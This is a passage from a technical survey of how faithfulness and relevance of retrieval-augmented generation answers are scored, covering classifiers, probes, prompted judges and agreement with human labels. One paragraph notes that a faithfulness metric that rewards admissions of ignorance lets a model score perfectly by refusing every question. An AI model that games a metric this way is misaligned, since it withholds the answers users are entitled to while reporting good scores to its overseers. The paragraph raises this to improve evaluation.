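| HHEM-2.1-Open, 110 million parameters | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o with the best of three prompts | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |

The FaithBench figures are unfair to HHEM and GPT-4o, because FaithBench used both to select its hard cases. HHEM does well for its size, but it did poorly even on summaries from RAGTruth, a collection it was trained on. The researchers later built a second leaderboard based on a prompted judge.

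The errors matter when people use the scores to rank models. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites hallucination rates from Vectara's leaderboard in October 2026 of 6.5% to 19.2% for four companies' newest models, against 5.6% for GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The newer models may really be less faithful. They may also paraphrase more freely, in ways the classifier misreads.

MiniCheck concentrates on the training data. Its classifier is meant to check every fact in a sentence and combine evidence from several places, so GPT-4 constructs training examples that require both. For example, if the claim is that customers may return laptops within 30 days, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, such as "Laptops are class B goods" and "Customers may return class B goods within 30 days." It then writes one document with both sentences, which supports the claim,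 and another with only one of them, which doesn't. A second method starts from real news articles. GPT-4 summarises part of an article, then checks which facts in the summary still have support when one sentence at a time is deleted from that part.

This produced 14,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 difficult ones from an existing entailment dataset and trained Flan-T5-large, which has 770 million parameters, on the combined set. On LLM-AggreFact, MiniCheck reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for AlignScore. The same model scored 59.9% when trained without the constructed examples. Those examples helped even though three of the researchers checked 80 of them and found about one label in five wrong. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

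LLM-AggreFact has since added RAGTruth as an eleventh dataset, and the leaders have changed. In November 2026, "decision models" held the top five places. These models pick an answer from a fixed list and give it a probability, without writing any text. Unlike HHEM, they accept any question. The best of them, nimble-v4-max, has 27 billion parameters and averages 79.45%. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells fact-checking, combined two decision models with a general language model and scored 79.51%, which is a tie. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports 77.4% for MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version and 78.1% for its own 1-billion-parameter model, which was trained to write out its reasoning before answering.

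Scores on the benchmark may be close to the highest its labels allow. On one of its datasets, ExpertQA, GPT-4 scored 59.2% in 2024 and the six leading models of 2026 score between 59.0% and 60.6%. Judges have improved a lot elsewhere, so it seems likely that the labels or documents are at fault here. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) similarly argues that annotators left many unfaithful spans in RAGTruth unmarked, so a detector loses points for finding them.

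### Detectors that mark words

Span detectors classify each token of the answer separately, so they can show the developer that shipping is the problem in answer B, which a single score can't. In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) give their model the context, question and answer as one input of up to 4,096 tokens. The model outputs the probability that each answer token is unsupported. The program marks tokens above 0.5 and joins neighbouring ones, so for answer B it should highlight "shipping is free". During training, the error is computed only on the model's predictions for answer tokens.

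Kovács and Recski trained and tested the detector on separate parts of RAGTruth. The larger version, with 396 million parameters, found unfaithful answers with an F1 of 79%, against 63% for a prompted GPT-4 Turbo, which flagged too many faithful answers. The detector's F1 was 89% on business descriptions but only 70% on question answering and 60% on news summaries. Its F1 for marking the right characters was 59% overall. Exact marking is difficult because the spans are short. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* reports a median of five tokens, so missing two loses 40% of a typical span.

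*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that these figures can't be compared with MiniCheck's because the training data, test settings and measures all differ. LettuceDetect also had the advantage of training on answers from the same six models that wrote its test answers.

A newer approach uses a language model's internal activations. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) run the context and answer through an open model and train a small classifier, called a probe, on its activations. The open model doesn't have to be the one that wrote the answer, so the method also works on answers from closed models. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfaithful answer as more suspicious than a random faithful one, where 0.5 is guessing. Probes reached 0.88 to 0.89 on RAGTruth. Averaging a probe's score with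 a span detector's gave 0.924, against 0.864 for the span detector alone. Asking the same open models for a verdict in words scored at least 0.166 lower than using their activations.

### Long contexts

RAGTruth's contexts are short, so Chen and colleagues also tested detectors on TRIVIA+, whose contexts can be very long. They didn't include HHEM, MiniCheck or LettuceDetect. They trained Mistral-7B as a judge on labelled examples from the same collection, and prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, as another judge. The third method, SelfCheckGPT, has a model answer the question several times and looks for claims that the other answers don't support. The table gives F1 for finding unfaithful answers.

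| Detector | Uses labels? | All contexts | Under 1,000 characters | Over 5,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, prompted | No | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Claude, with three labelled examples | Yes | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Claude, with an automatically improved prompt | Yes | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-7B, trained | Yes | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | No | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.51 |

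The plain prompted judge did as well as any detector that used labels, and its score fell the least on long contexts, by 0.09, compared with 0.22 for the trained Mistral and 0.23 for SelfCheckGPT, the largest drop. But the trained Mistral did better on RAGTruth's questions, scoring 0.67 against the prompted judge's 0.62. The comparison slightly favored Mistral and SelfCheckGPT, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave each its highest F1.

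Some of the drop in F1 on long contexts may occur because F1 tends to fall when there are fewer unfaithful answers. That would affect every detector, so the trained Mistral's larger drop looks more like a real weakness.

### Cheap judges and unfamiliar material

A classifier costs much less to run than a general model. Suppose the shop's 7,200 test answers contain three claims each. Checking them with a classifier would cost about 40 cents at the prices in *MiniCheck*. Using GPT-6 Astra, a leading general model in autumn 2026, would cost about $190 at the prices measured in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026). LettuceDetect handles 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor, so it would finish the whole set in two to four minutes and could also check each answer before the customer sees it.

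Scores from a downloaded classifier are also easier to reproduce. Anyone who keeps a copy can run it a year later and get practically the same scores, whereas a provider may change or withdraw a hosted model. But stable scores are not evidence of accuracy, because the classifier will also repeat its mistakes.

Judges with similar accuracy can differ in how often they pass unsupported claims. Do Rosario and Atef, who work for the chatbot company CustomGPT.ai, tested GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a decision model that costs 187 times less, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Balanced accuracy was 73.8% for Astra and 73.3% for Jev, too close to separate on so few claims. But Jev passed 23% of the unsupported claims, while Astra passed only 14%. A shop trying to stop answer D may find Astra worth the higher price.

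They also had Jev judge the claims it had high confidence in and Astra judge the rest. This cost about a third as much as using Astra for everything and was about as accurate, but it still accepted 19% of unsupported claims. Sending the same share of claims to Astra at random worked just as well, so Jev's confidence predicted its errors poorly.

The greatest risk with a small classifier is that it will fail on material unlike its training data. *ThinknCheck* reports that MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version scored 50.0% on scientific claims, no better than always giving the same verdict. In *PremiseCheck* (2026), it had an AUROC of only 0.595 at finding factual errors in peer reviews, although that task is hard for other models too. A new language can also require new training. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) reports having to generate examples and train another model to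 use LettuceDetect in Danish and Icelandic.

A classifier can perform much worse on a different task even when the text is similar. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that uses MiniCheck because its users' questions must not leave their own computers. Before relying on MiniCheck, the developers tested it on 120 labelled RAGTruth answers. Its AUROC was 0.95 on question answering, the task they needed, and about 0.71 and 0.72 on the other two tasks. At two minutes each, the shop could label 120 of its own answers in four hours, which would probably be enough to reveal a gap that wide.

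## Language models prompted to judge

A prompted judge needs no special training, so the developer only has to write new instructions for new material or a new task. This avoids the main weakness of small classifiers, but the verdicts depend on how the developer words the instructions and divides up the work.

### How RAGAS computes its three scores

RAGAS is the best-known early design, and other packages still copy its methods. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) presents scores designed to work without reference answers or human labels, and uses OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as the judge.

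The faithfulness score takes two prompts. In the first, the model receives the question and the answer and rewrites each sentence as one or more short statements. In the second, it receives the context and the statements, and gives each one a brief explanation followed by yes or no. If S is the set of statements and V is the set that the model finds supported, then:

F = |V| / |S|

For answer B, which promises 30 days with a receipt and free shipping, the statements might be:

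| Statement | Does the policy support it? |
|---|---|
| A customer can return a laptop within 30 days. | Yes |
| The return requires a receipt. | Yes |
| Shipping is free. | No |

F is then 2/3, or 0.67. Like any claim-level score, F depends on how the model splits the answer. It would rise to 3/4 if the model also listed "The shop accepts laptop returns". The second prompt can also produce errors, for example if the model accepts the free shipping claim because many shops offer free shipping.

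A bare refusal yields no statements, so RAGAS gives no score. Users have also reported missing scores for ordinary factual answers, so a missing score doesn't always mean the answer made no claims. If a developer averages only the scores that exist, the average for a system that usually refuses reflects only the few questions it answered.

Other tools do score an answer that admits to not knowing, and the faithfulness prompt in TruLens gives it the highest grade. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that a model could then earn 100% for faithfulness by refusing every question. In its tests, a small GPT-5 model told not to make things up scored almost perfectly on faithfulness in the same conditions where it failed to find the facts.

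Another toolkit, DeepEval, scores faithfulness by looking for claims that contradict the context. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers written with retrieved passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902. Answers written without passages scored 0.978, because an empty context can't contradict anything. The RAGAS formula should give those answers a score near 0, since no claim has support in an empty context.

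For answer relevance, RAGAS works backwards. The model sees only the answer and writes n questions that it might be answering. A second model turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the average similarity between these questions and the customer's real question q:

AR = (1/n) × Σ sim(q, qᵢ)

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. If answer A leads to three questions with similarities of 0.97, 0.93 and 0.86, AR is 0.92. Answer C would lead to questions about opened software, which should score lower.

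The method can penalise an incomplete answer. *Response Relevancy*, a page of the Ragas documentation, gives the example of a question about where France is and what its capital is. The answer "France is in western Europe" leads only to questions about location. But a short answer that is clear to the customer can also lose points. From "30 days, with a receipt", the model might guess that the question was about refunds on shoes. A vague answer may score higher than it should. "The shop's policy sets how long you have to return a laptop" doesn't give the customer the time limit, but the model may still guess the original question from it.

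The scores also have no obvious pass mark. In the documentation's example, a direct and complete answer about the date of the first Super Bowl scores 0.917. The current method also has the model flag noncommittal answers. AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which copies the RAGAS logic, sets the score to 0 if the model flags every attempt, so a correct refusal will probably score 0 too.

For context relevance, the model copies out the sentences that could help answer the question:

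CR = (sentences copied out) / (sentences in the context)

One of the two sentences in the shop's returns policy gives the laptop deadline, so CR is 0.50. If the retriever also fetches six sentences of opening hours, CR drops to 1/8, or 0.13, although the customer's answer is still there. The formula measures the share of retrieved sentences that are useful, which may explain why RAGAS matched so few of the yes-or-no relevance labels in the ARES tests. Es and colleagues found context relevance the hardest of the three properties to judge, because GPT-3.5 often had trouble picking out the right sentences, especially in long contexts.

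### How well RAGAS worked, and what has changed

To test the scores, Es and colleagues built pairs from 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022. For each faithfulness pair, a model wrote one answer with access to the page and one without. For answer relevance, the second answer was deliberately incomplete. For context relevance, the second context had extra, less relevant sentences. The table shows how often each method's choice matched the human annotators' choice.

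| Method | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Context relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 95% | 78% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 scores each item from 0 to 10 | 72% | 52% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 chooses between the two | 54% | 40% | 52% |

Guessing would score 50%. The 95% score is less impressive than it looks, because the events were too recent for the model to know about, so the answers it wrote without the page must often have been largely invented. Telling invented answers from ones based on the page is much easier than noticing one added claim about shipping.

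RAGAS still uses the same faithfulness formula, according to Ragas' *Faithfulness*, though developers can now have Vectara's HHEM classifier check the statements. The toolkit no longer counts sentences to measure context relevance. In Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics*, two differently worded prompts each rate the whole context from 0 to 2, and the program halves the ratings and averages them. The documentation cites lower cost and fewer problems with sentence boundaries as reasons. The opening hours would now lower the score less, since a judge could still give the context a 2.

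The toolkit can also rate the faithfulness of a whole answer on the same 0–2 scale. Answer B would probably get a 1 from both prompts and so score 0.50. This method uses less text than checking statements, but the developer can't see from the score that shipping was the problem.

The core metrics have also changed. *ragR* lists four: faithfulness, answer relevance, context precision and context recall. Context precision measures whether useful passages come near the top of the results. Context recall is the share of the claims in a reference answer that the context supports, so it requires a reference answer, a requirement the original design was meant to avoid.

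### The TruLens prompts

TruLens, the source of the three-question scheme, has the model give a grade from 0 to 3 on each question. Snowflake's *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics* prints the prompts, which assign the model a role and then give the criteria, the scale and the text to judge. The context relevance prompt also includes worked examples.

The judge grades context relevance separately for each passage but checks faithfulness against all the passages together. It could therefore accept a 30-day claim that depends on two passages about class B goods but rate one of those passages as barely relevant.

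For faithfulness, the program splits the answer into claims and removes any without factual content. Before giving a grade, the model must describe where the context supports each claim or write that it found nothing. Developers can check this evidence. With GPT-4o as the judge, the method had a slightly lower kappa on LLM-AggreFact than the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck (0.54 against 0.55) but a higher F1 (0.81 against 0.78).

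The answer relevance prompt is less consistent. Under its instructions, a confidently false answer scores 0, but Snowflake also explains that an incorrect answer can be perfectly relevant. Answer D, which says 14 days, could therefore get the lowest or highest score, depending on which idea the model follows. In Snowflake's test, the judge rejected about a third of the right answers. It accepted almost none of the wrong ones, but these came from unrelated questions and were easy to spot.

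### UMBRELA

*UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) presents an open tool that uses GPT-4o to judge only the relevance of passages. It rebuilds a method from researchers at Microsoft Bing, who had reported that language models could grade search results about as well as people but had released no software. The TREC 2024 RAG track then used the tool to grade passages for all 301 questions, as *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) describes.

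The prompt begins with the 0–3 scale from TREC's Deep Learning tracks, followed by extra guidance on choosing a grade, the query and the passage. It then divides the task into steps:

1. Consider what the searcher probably wants.
2. Measure how well the passage matches that intent.
3. Measure how trustworthy the passage is.
4. Weigh these aspects and choose a whole number from 0 to 3.

The prompt forbids written reasoning, so the model outputs only the final score. GPT-4o also generates no hidden reasoning before it replies, so it's unclear how much the steps help.

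Some of the instructions also conflict. The scale gives a score of 3 to a passage that is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer, but the extra guidance reserves 3 for a passage that is "only and entirely" about the topic. The shop's policy contains the exact deadline for laptops but also a sentence about software, so it would probably get a 2. Step 3 adds trustworthiness, which isn't in the scale that TREC assessors used.

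UMBRELA agrees only moderately with those assessors on individual passages, but it ranks systems much as they do. Its prompt is public, so others can easily rerun it. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) reused the prompt unchanged on a range of large and small models.

Snowflake compared UMBRELA with its own context relevance judge on the same TREC passages, with GPT-4o behind both:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
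|---|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| TruLens | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The TruLens judge finds more of the relevant passages but also accepts more irrelevant ones. A likely reason is that its scale allows a 2 for a passage that doesn't contain enough to answer the question, whereas TREC's scale requires at least some answer for a 2. Snowflake's test counted 2 and 3 as relevant on both scales.

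### FaithJudge shows the judge other models' mistakes

General instructions can't list in advance the mistakes that models will make with a particular source. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* presents FaithJudge, which shows the judge how people labelled other models' answers from the same source. When the judge assesses one of the ten summaries of a FaithBench article, it receives the other nine, with the words that annotators marked, the related parts of the article and the type of error.

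If the shop had labelled earlier answers to the laptop question, the judge's prompt might include "shipping is free" marked as unsupported. The judge would then be more likely to detect when another model makes the same unsupported claim in different words.

| Method on FaithBench | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best classifier (HHEM, one claim at a time) | 66.7% |
| Best plain prompt (o3-mini) | 68.8% |
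| FaithJudge with GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| FaithJudge with o3-mini | 84.0% |

The best plain prompt and the best version of FaithJudge both used o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, so the labelled examples probably account for most of the 15-point gain. These figures exclude the fifth of summaries that people labelled benign or questionable. When the researchers counted those as unfaithful, FaithJudge scored 77.6% and a plain prompt 65.2%. The gain was smaller on RAGTruth's question answering, where FaithJudge scored 85.4% and a plain prompt 81.6%.

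FaithJudge's ranking of the ten models that wrote the summaries was also closer to the human ranking than that of Vectara's older leaderboard. FaithJudge ordered 6 of the 45 pairs of models differently from the human ranking, while the older leaderboard ordered 16 differently. Those counts give Kendall's tau values of about 0.73 and 0.29.

FaithJudge needs human labels for every source, which limits its use in RAG. With the shop's three retrievers and four passage lengths, each question can have 12 different contexts. An answer that is unfaithful to one context may be faithful to another, so its label can't be reused when the context changes. FaithJudge is therefore best suited to a fixed benchmark, or to comparing writer models and prompts while the retriever stays the same.

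### FACTS Grounding uses two judges

Google DeepMind's benchmark FACTS Grounding has no labelled answers to show its judges, and combines two of them instead. It has 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, used three judges, partly because models tend to favour their own outputs. The current version, from Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and scores a system as follows:

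1. Each judge reads the request, the document and the answer. It passes the answer only if every claim either has support or doesn't need any.
2. The same two models check whether the answer deals adequately with the request. "The company faced challenges in Q3" is a faithful but useless reply to someone who asked why revenue fell.
3. The program counts inadequate answers as inaccurate, however faithful they are.
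4. It works out the share of answers that each judge passed, and averages the two shares.

Suppose Gemini passes 80 of 100 answers and GPT-5 passes 70. If five of the answers that both passed are evasive, the score is (75 + 65) / 2 = 70%.

Cheng and colleagues checked the judges on 320 answers that people had rated. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Judge | Unfaithful answers caught (of 68) | Faithful answers rejected (of 252) | Share of all answers passed |
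|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 64% |

People passed 79% of these answers, while the two judges passed 70% on average, which is more than eight points too low. Averaging can cancel errors only if the judges err in opposite directions, and here both were too strict overall. A leaderboard score of 70% doesn't show that 30% of a system's answers were unfaithful or evasive.

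Both judges were also right less often than a judge that passed every answer, which would match people 79% of the time. Google therefore chose its judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful answers. Both score about 65 out of 100 on this measure, compared with 44 for the judge that passes every answer.

### Whole answers or single claims

For the earlier version of FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts with each of three models, which helps show how closely a prompt should make the judge examine an answer. The first figure in each cell is the share of unfaithful answers that the judge wrongly passed, and the second is the share of faithful answers that it wrongly rejected.

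| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole answer | 94% / 1% | 95% / 4% | 73% / 7% |
| Look at spans of the answer | 65% / 10% | 79% / 10% | 21% / 22% |
| Structured output (JSON) | 32% / 17% | 56% / 5% | 34% / 35% |
| Structured output with a double-check | 18% / 39% | 37% / 21% | 26% / 49% |

When asked for a single verdict, GPT-4o missed nearly every unfaithful answer. More detailed prompts caught far more of them but usually also rejected more good answers. The best prompt also depended on the model. By macro-F1, structured output was best for GPT-4o and Gemini but among the worse prompts for Claude.

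All of these prompts give the judge the whole answer. Splitting it into separate claims first, as RAGAS does, doesn't always help. On the four collections that Vectara's researchers used, the RAGAS prompt gave the small model Llama 3.1 8B an average balanced accuracy of 67.8%, against 58.6% for the better of two whole-summary prompts. GPT-4o did worse with separate claims (73.0%) than with whole summaries (77.4%). The prompts differed in other ways too, but a strong model may benefit less from having the answer split, and it can lose information when a claim is separated from the claims around it.

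Checking many parts also creates more chances for error. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries, and the open model Qwen3-32B disagreed with these labels on 10–14% of sentences, depending on the collection. If a judge made that many mistakes on faithful sentences, independently of each other, an entirely faithful five-sentence answer would pass every check only 46–59% of the time. A developer who needs to find the faulty claim can tolerate these false alarms and read the flagged claims. For a single pass-or-fail verdict, a strong model that reads the whole answer and points to any unsupported words seems better.

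### One judge or several

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time, but it stays at 80% if they all make the same mistakes. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) used a panel of three judges that was unanimous on 98.9% of 11,080 gradings, so the second and third judges changed very little. The judges may have agreed because the cases were easy or because they share blind spots, so their agreement alone isn't evidence of accuracy.

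The FaithJudge results suggest choosing judges of similar strength for a panel. A panel of o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick beat o3-mini alone by 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points on three of four sets of answers, but did worse on the fourth, RAGTruth's question answering. On the clearer FaithBench cases, adding three weaker judges to o3-mini and taking a vote lowered the score from 84.0% to 80.2%.

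The choice of judge affects error rates more than rankings. The three judges on the first panel flagged 52, 31 and 71 of the same 511 answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, or 6% to 14%. When each judge ranked the three panel members as writers, all of them put Llama 4 Maverick last and differed only on the order of the other two. One judge may be enough for a developer who wants to know which writer model is better, but the error rate that judge reports could easily be off by a factor of two.

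### Pairs, examples and written reasoning

Most of the judges described so far are pointwise, meaning they score one answer at a time. A pairwise judge chooses the better of two answers. Pairwise judging was the weakest method in the RAGAS tests, perhaps partly because the order of the answers can influence the choice. Those tests used 50 pairs and GPT-3.5, so they are weak evidence about current models.

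But pairwise judging also doesn't establish whether either answer is good enough to show a customer, and the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of versions. The shop's 36 versions make 630 pairs, so comparing every pair on 200 questions takes 126,000 judgements, while scoring each answer separately takes 7,200. Pairwise judging is probably best kept for a final choice between two or three versions.

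Labelled examples help most when they come from the same source as the answer. They raised FaithJudge's score on FaithBench by about 15 points. As the number of examples grew, it caught more errors with only a few more false alarms. General examples have helped less. Chen and colleagues gave Claude three, but its F1 on TRIVIA+ didn't improve. Snowflake added examples automatically and found that they didn't generalise well to new inputs.

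There is less evidence about written reasoning, because the judges that use it usually differ in other ways too. TruLens requires it for judging faithfulness, while UMBRELA forbids it for judging relevance. With the best plain prompt, the reasoning model o3-mini averaged 76.2% across Vectara's four collections, compared with 77.4% for GPT-4o, but o3-mini did better than GPT-4o when given FaithJudge's examples. The safer argument for written reasoning is that a person can check a quoted passage much faster than an unexplained score.

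### How much the wording matters

Cheng and colleagues changed the judges' prompt for the current version of FACTS Grounding and describe the change as slight. The counts below also follow from their published percentages.

| Judge | Prompt | Unfaithful answers caught (of 68) | Faithful answers rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Old | 19 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | New | 46 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Old | 23 | 24 |
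| Gemini 2.0 Flash | New | 7 | 13 |

The same prompt edit made GPT-5 much stricter and Gemini 2.0 Flash much more lenient, so a prompt tuned for one judge model may not suit another.

Two sentences added to the prompt greatly improved the precision of Snowflake's faithfulness judge. One was a warning against giving high scores without clear evidence, and the other was an instruction to consider indirect evidence. An automatic prompt optimiser wrote both when run on RAGTruth, where the judge had been too lenient. The same optimiser failed when Snowflake ran it on the entire benchmark, apparently because different datasets needed different corrections.

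Relevance judges are also sensitive to prompt wording. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) tested 15 versions of a prompt in five tones and reports that tone changed how strict the judge was. Experience in writing prompts doesn't guarantee a usable one. For *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* (2025), researchers collected prompts from 15 human experts and 15 language models, and had to discard those from three experts and three models.

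A fuller description of what the searcher wants can help the judge. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) gave the open model gpt-oss-120b such descriptions for two TREC collections of short queries, and some of the descriptions raised its agreement with human labels. On an older collection that already had full descriptions, none of the new ones worked as well as the originals. The shop could tell its judge that the customer wants the deadline for a return, not the location of the service desk.

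Developers can tune a prompt on one set of labelled answers and test it on another. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) labelled 540 outputs for faithfulness and revised its prompt to match the labels more closely, then tested the prompt on those outputs and on 108 others kept aside. The researchers tuned the prompt with DeepSeek V4 Pro and tested the final version on that model and four other set-ups. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the human labels on both sets, but it was too expensive for the full study, so they used Kimi K3, a cheaper model whose agreement with people they had already measured.

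## Agreement with human judgement

Item-level agreement (on single answers) and system-level agreement (on the ranking of whole systems) need separate tests, because a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

### Why rankings can survive errors

Suppose a share p of a system's answers is faithful. The judge passes a share a of the faithful answers and a share b of the unfaithful ones, so the system's expected score is:

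score = a × p + b × (1 − p) = b + (a − b) × p

In the first section's table of 200 answers, the judge passed 95% of the faithful answers and 45% of the unfaithful ones. At those rates, a system with 60% faithful answers would score about 75%, and one with 80% faithful answers would score about 85%. Both scores are too high, and the gap between the systems shrinks from 20 points to 10, but their order is correct. With 200 test questions, each score also has a standard error of two or three points, so the judge can easily rank two nearly tied systems in the wrong order.

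The ranking is reliable only if a and b are the same for every system. Suppose the better system's unfaithful answers contradict the context, like answer D, while the worse system's unfaithful answers add plausible claims, like answer B. If the judge passes 45% of the contradictions but 90% of the additions, the better system still scores 85%, but the worse one, with only 70% faithful answers, scores 93% and ranks higher. More test questions wouldn't fix this, because the errors don't cancel out.

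In a small test reported in *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), three people and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored a university chatbot's answers to 43 questions about deferring exams, on a scale from 0 to 2. For faithfulness, GPT-5.4 gave the same score as the human consensus on 28 of 39 answers, and weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.40. Yet the average scores were almost identical, at 1.63 for the people and 1.67 for GPT-5.4.

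For correctness, kappa was only 0.14, and GPT-5.4's average score was 0.20 higher than the human average. When the researchers replaced the chatbot's compressed language model with the full version, kappa rose to 0.46 and the human average rose by 0.19. GPT-5.4's average rose by only about 0.04, because it had overrated the compressed model's answers by more. With so few questions, this could partly be chance, but a developer who relied on GPT-5.4's scores would have concluded that compression did almost no harm.

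### Citation support at TREC 2024

The 56% agreement between GPT-4o and human assessors in the TREC 2024 support study comes from 22 of the 36 topics. For those topics, the assessors labelled each sentence and its cited passage from scratch. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it. The averages below apply TREC's weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 to the label counts that Thakur and colleagues published.

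| | Labels | Same label | "No support": assessors | "No support": GPT-4o | Average support: assessors | Average support: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 6,742 | 56% | 35% | 18% | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Editing GPT-4o's labels | 4,165 | 72% | 31% | 19% | 0.56 | 0.65 |

GPT-4o's ranking of the 45 submissions correlated with the assessors' ranking (tau above 0.79 in both conditions), even though its scores averaged about 0.1 higher than theirs. In the most common disagreement, GPT-4o found partial support where the assessor found none. This happened in 15% of the pairs that people labelled from scratch.

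The rise from 56% to 72% has two plausible explanations. GPT-4o's label may have helped assessors notice something they would have missed, or it may have anchored them. The most extreme disagreement, where GPT-4o found full support and the assessor found none, was about as common in both conditions (5.9% and 6.3%), so the extra agreement came from closer cases. Anchoring would produce this pattern if assessors corrected plain errors and accepted doubtful labels, but close cases are also where a second opinion helps most. The topics also differed between the conditions, so the study can't separate these effects.

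Thakur and colleagues then took a random sample of 537 disagreements and had another person label them from scratch.

| Original condition | Agreed with GPT-4o | Agreed with the assessor | Agreed with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| Editing GPT-4o's labels | 52% | 37% | 11% |

This supports the view that the assessors were sometimes careless. One answer said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The passage gave both ages, but the assessor marked the answer as unsupported. The researchers found that assessors often missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. In another case, an assessor marked a sentence about Harry Styles as fully supported by a passage that didn't support it, perhaps relying on memory. Even in the second row, where the assessors had seen GPT-4o's label and deliberately overruled it, the independent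 person preferred GPT-4o's label more often.

However, the independent person may have been more lenient. They found full support in half of the sample, while the original assessors found no support in 47% of it. When GPT-4o and an assessor disagreed, GPT-4o usually gave the higher label, so a lenient reader would tend to agree with it even if the assessor had read carefully. GPT-4o also made plain mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same or ignoring the end of a sentence.

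The recheck also leaves out the labels on which GPT-4o and the assessors agreed. Even if the independent person had accepted all of them, that person would have agreed with GPT-4o on only about 78% of the pairs in the first condition, and with the assessors on about 70%. Thakur and colleagues conclude that language models can be a reliable alternative to human judges of support. Their results are good evidence that the models can rank systems, but much weaker evidence that a single label can be trusted.

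### How weak systems raise tau

UMBRELA, the prompted relevance judge, did even better at ranking retrievers. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* used it with GPT-4o to rank 77 runs (submitted sets of results) from 19 teams at TREC 2024. The rankings were close to those from fully manual grading, although people graded more strictly. In *LLM-Based Frameworks for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Upadhyay (2026) reports a tau of 0.86 or higher between the two.

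Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, re-examined a reported tau of 0.89 for 75 systems. Some of those systems were much worse than the rest, and almost any judge would rank them last. When Clarke and Dietz removed the bottom 15, tau fell to 0.84.

The weak systems had raised tau because UMBRELA and the assessors agreed on almost every pair that included one. The 75 systems make 2,775 pairs, and a tau of 0.89 means that UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed on about 150 of them. Without the 15 weak systems, there are 1,770 pairs and about 140 disagreements. The 1,005 pairs that included a weak system therefore accounted for only about 10 disagreements, which means UMBRELA ordered about 99% of them as people did, compared with 92% of the pairs among the better systems.

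A high tau can also hide a large error in one system's score. Clarke and Dietz point to a system that scored 0.81 with UMBRELA's grades but only 0.63 with human grades.

The shop's 36 versions of its assistant share most of their parts and probably differ much less than systems built by 19 separate teams. A tau of 0.89 at TREC is therefore weak evidence that the same judge can choose between two similar prompts. The shop would learn more by having people label answers from a few versions that the judge scores almost equally.

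Upadhyay describes a more modest use for a relevance judge, filling gaps in human labels. In tests on five TREC collections, researchers removed 10–90% of the labels and had a language model replace them. The resulting rankings were much closer to the originals than those produced by the usual practice of treating unlabelled passages as irrelevant.

### TREC 2025: similar ranks, different scores

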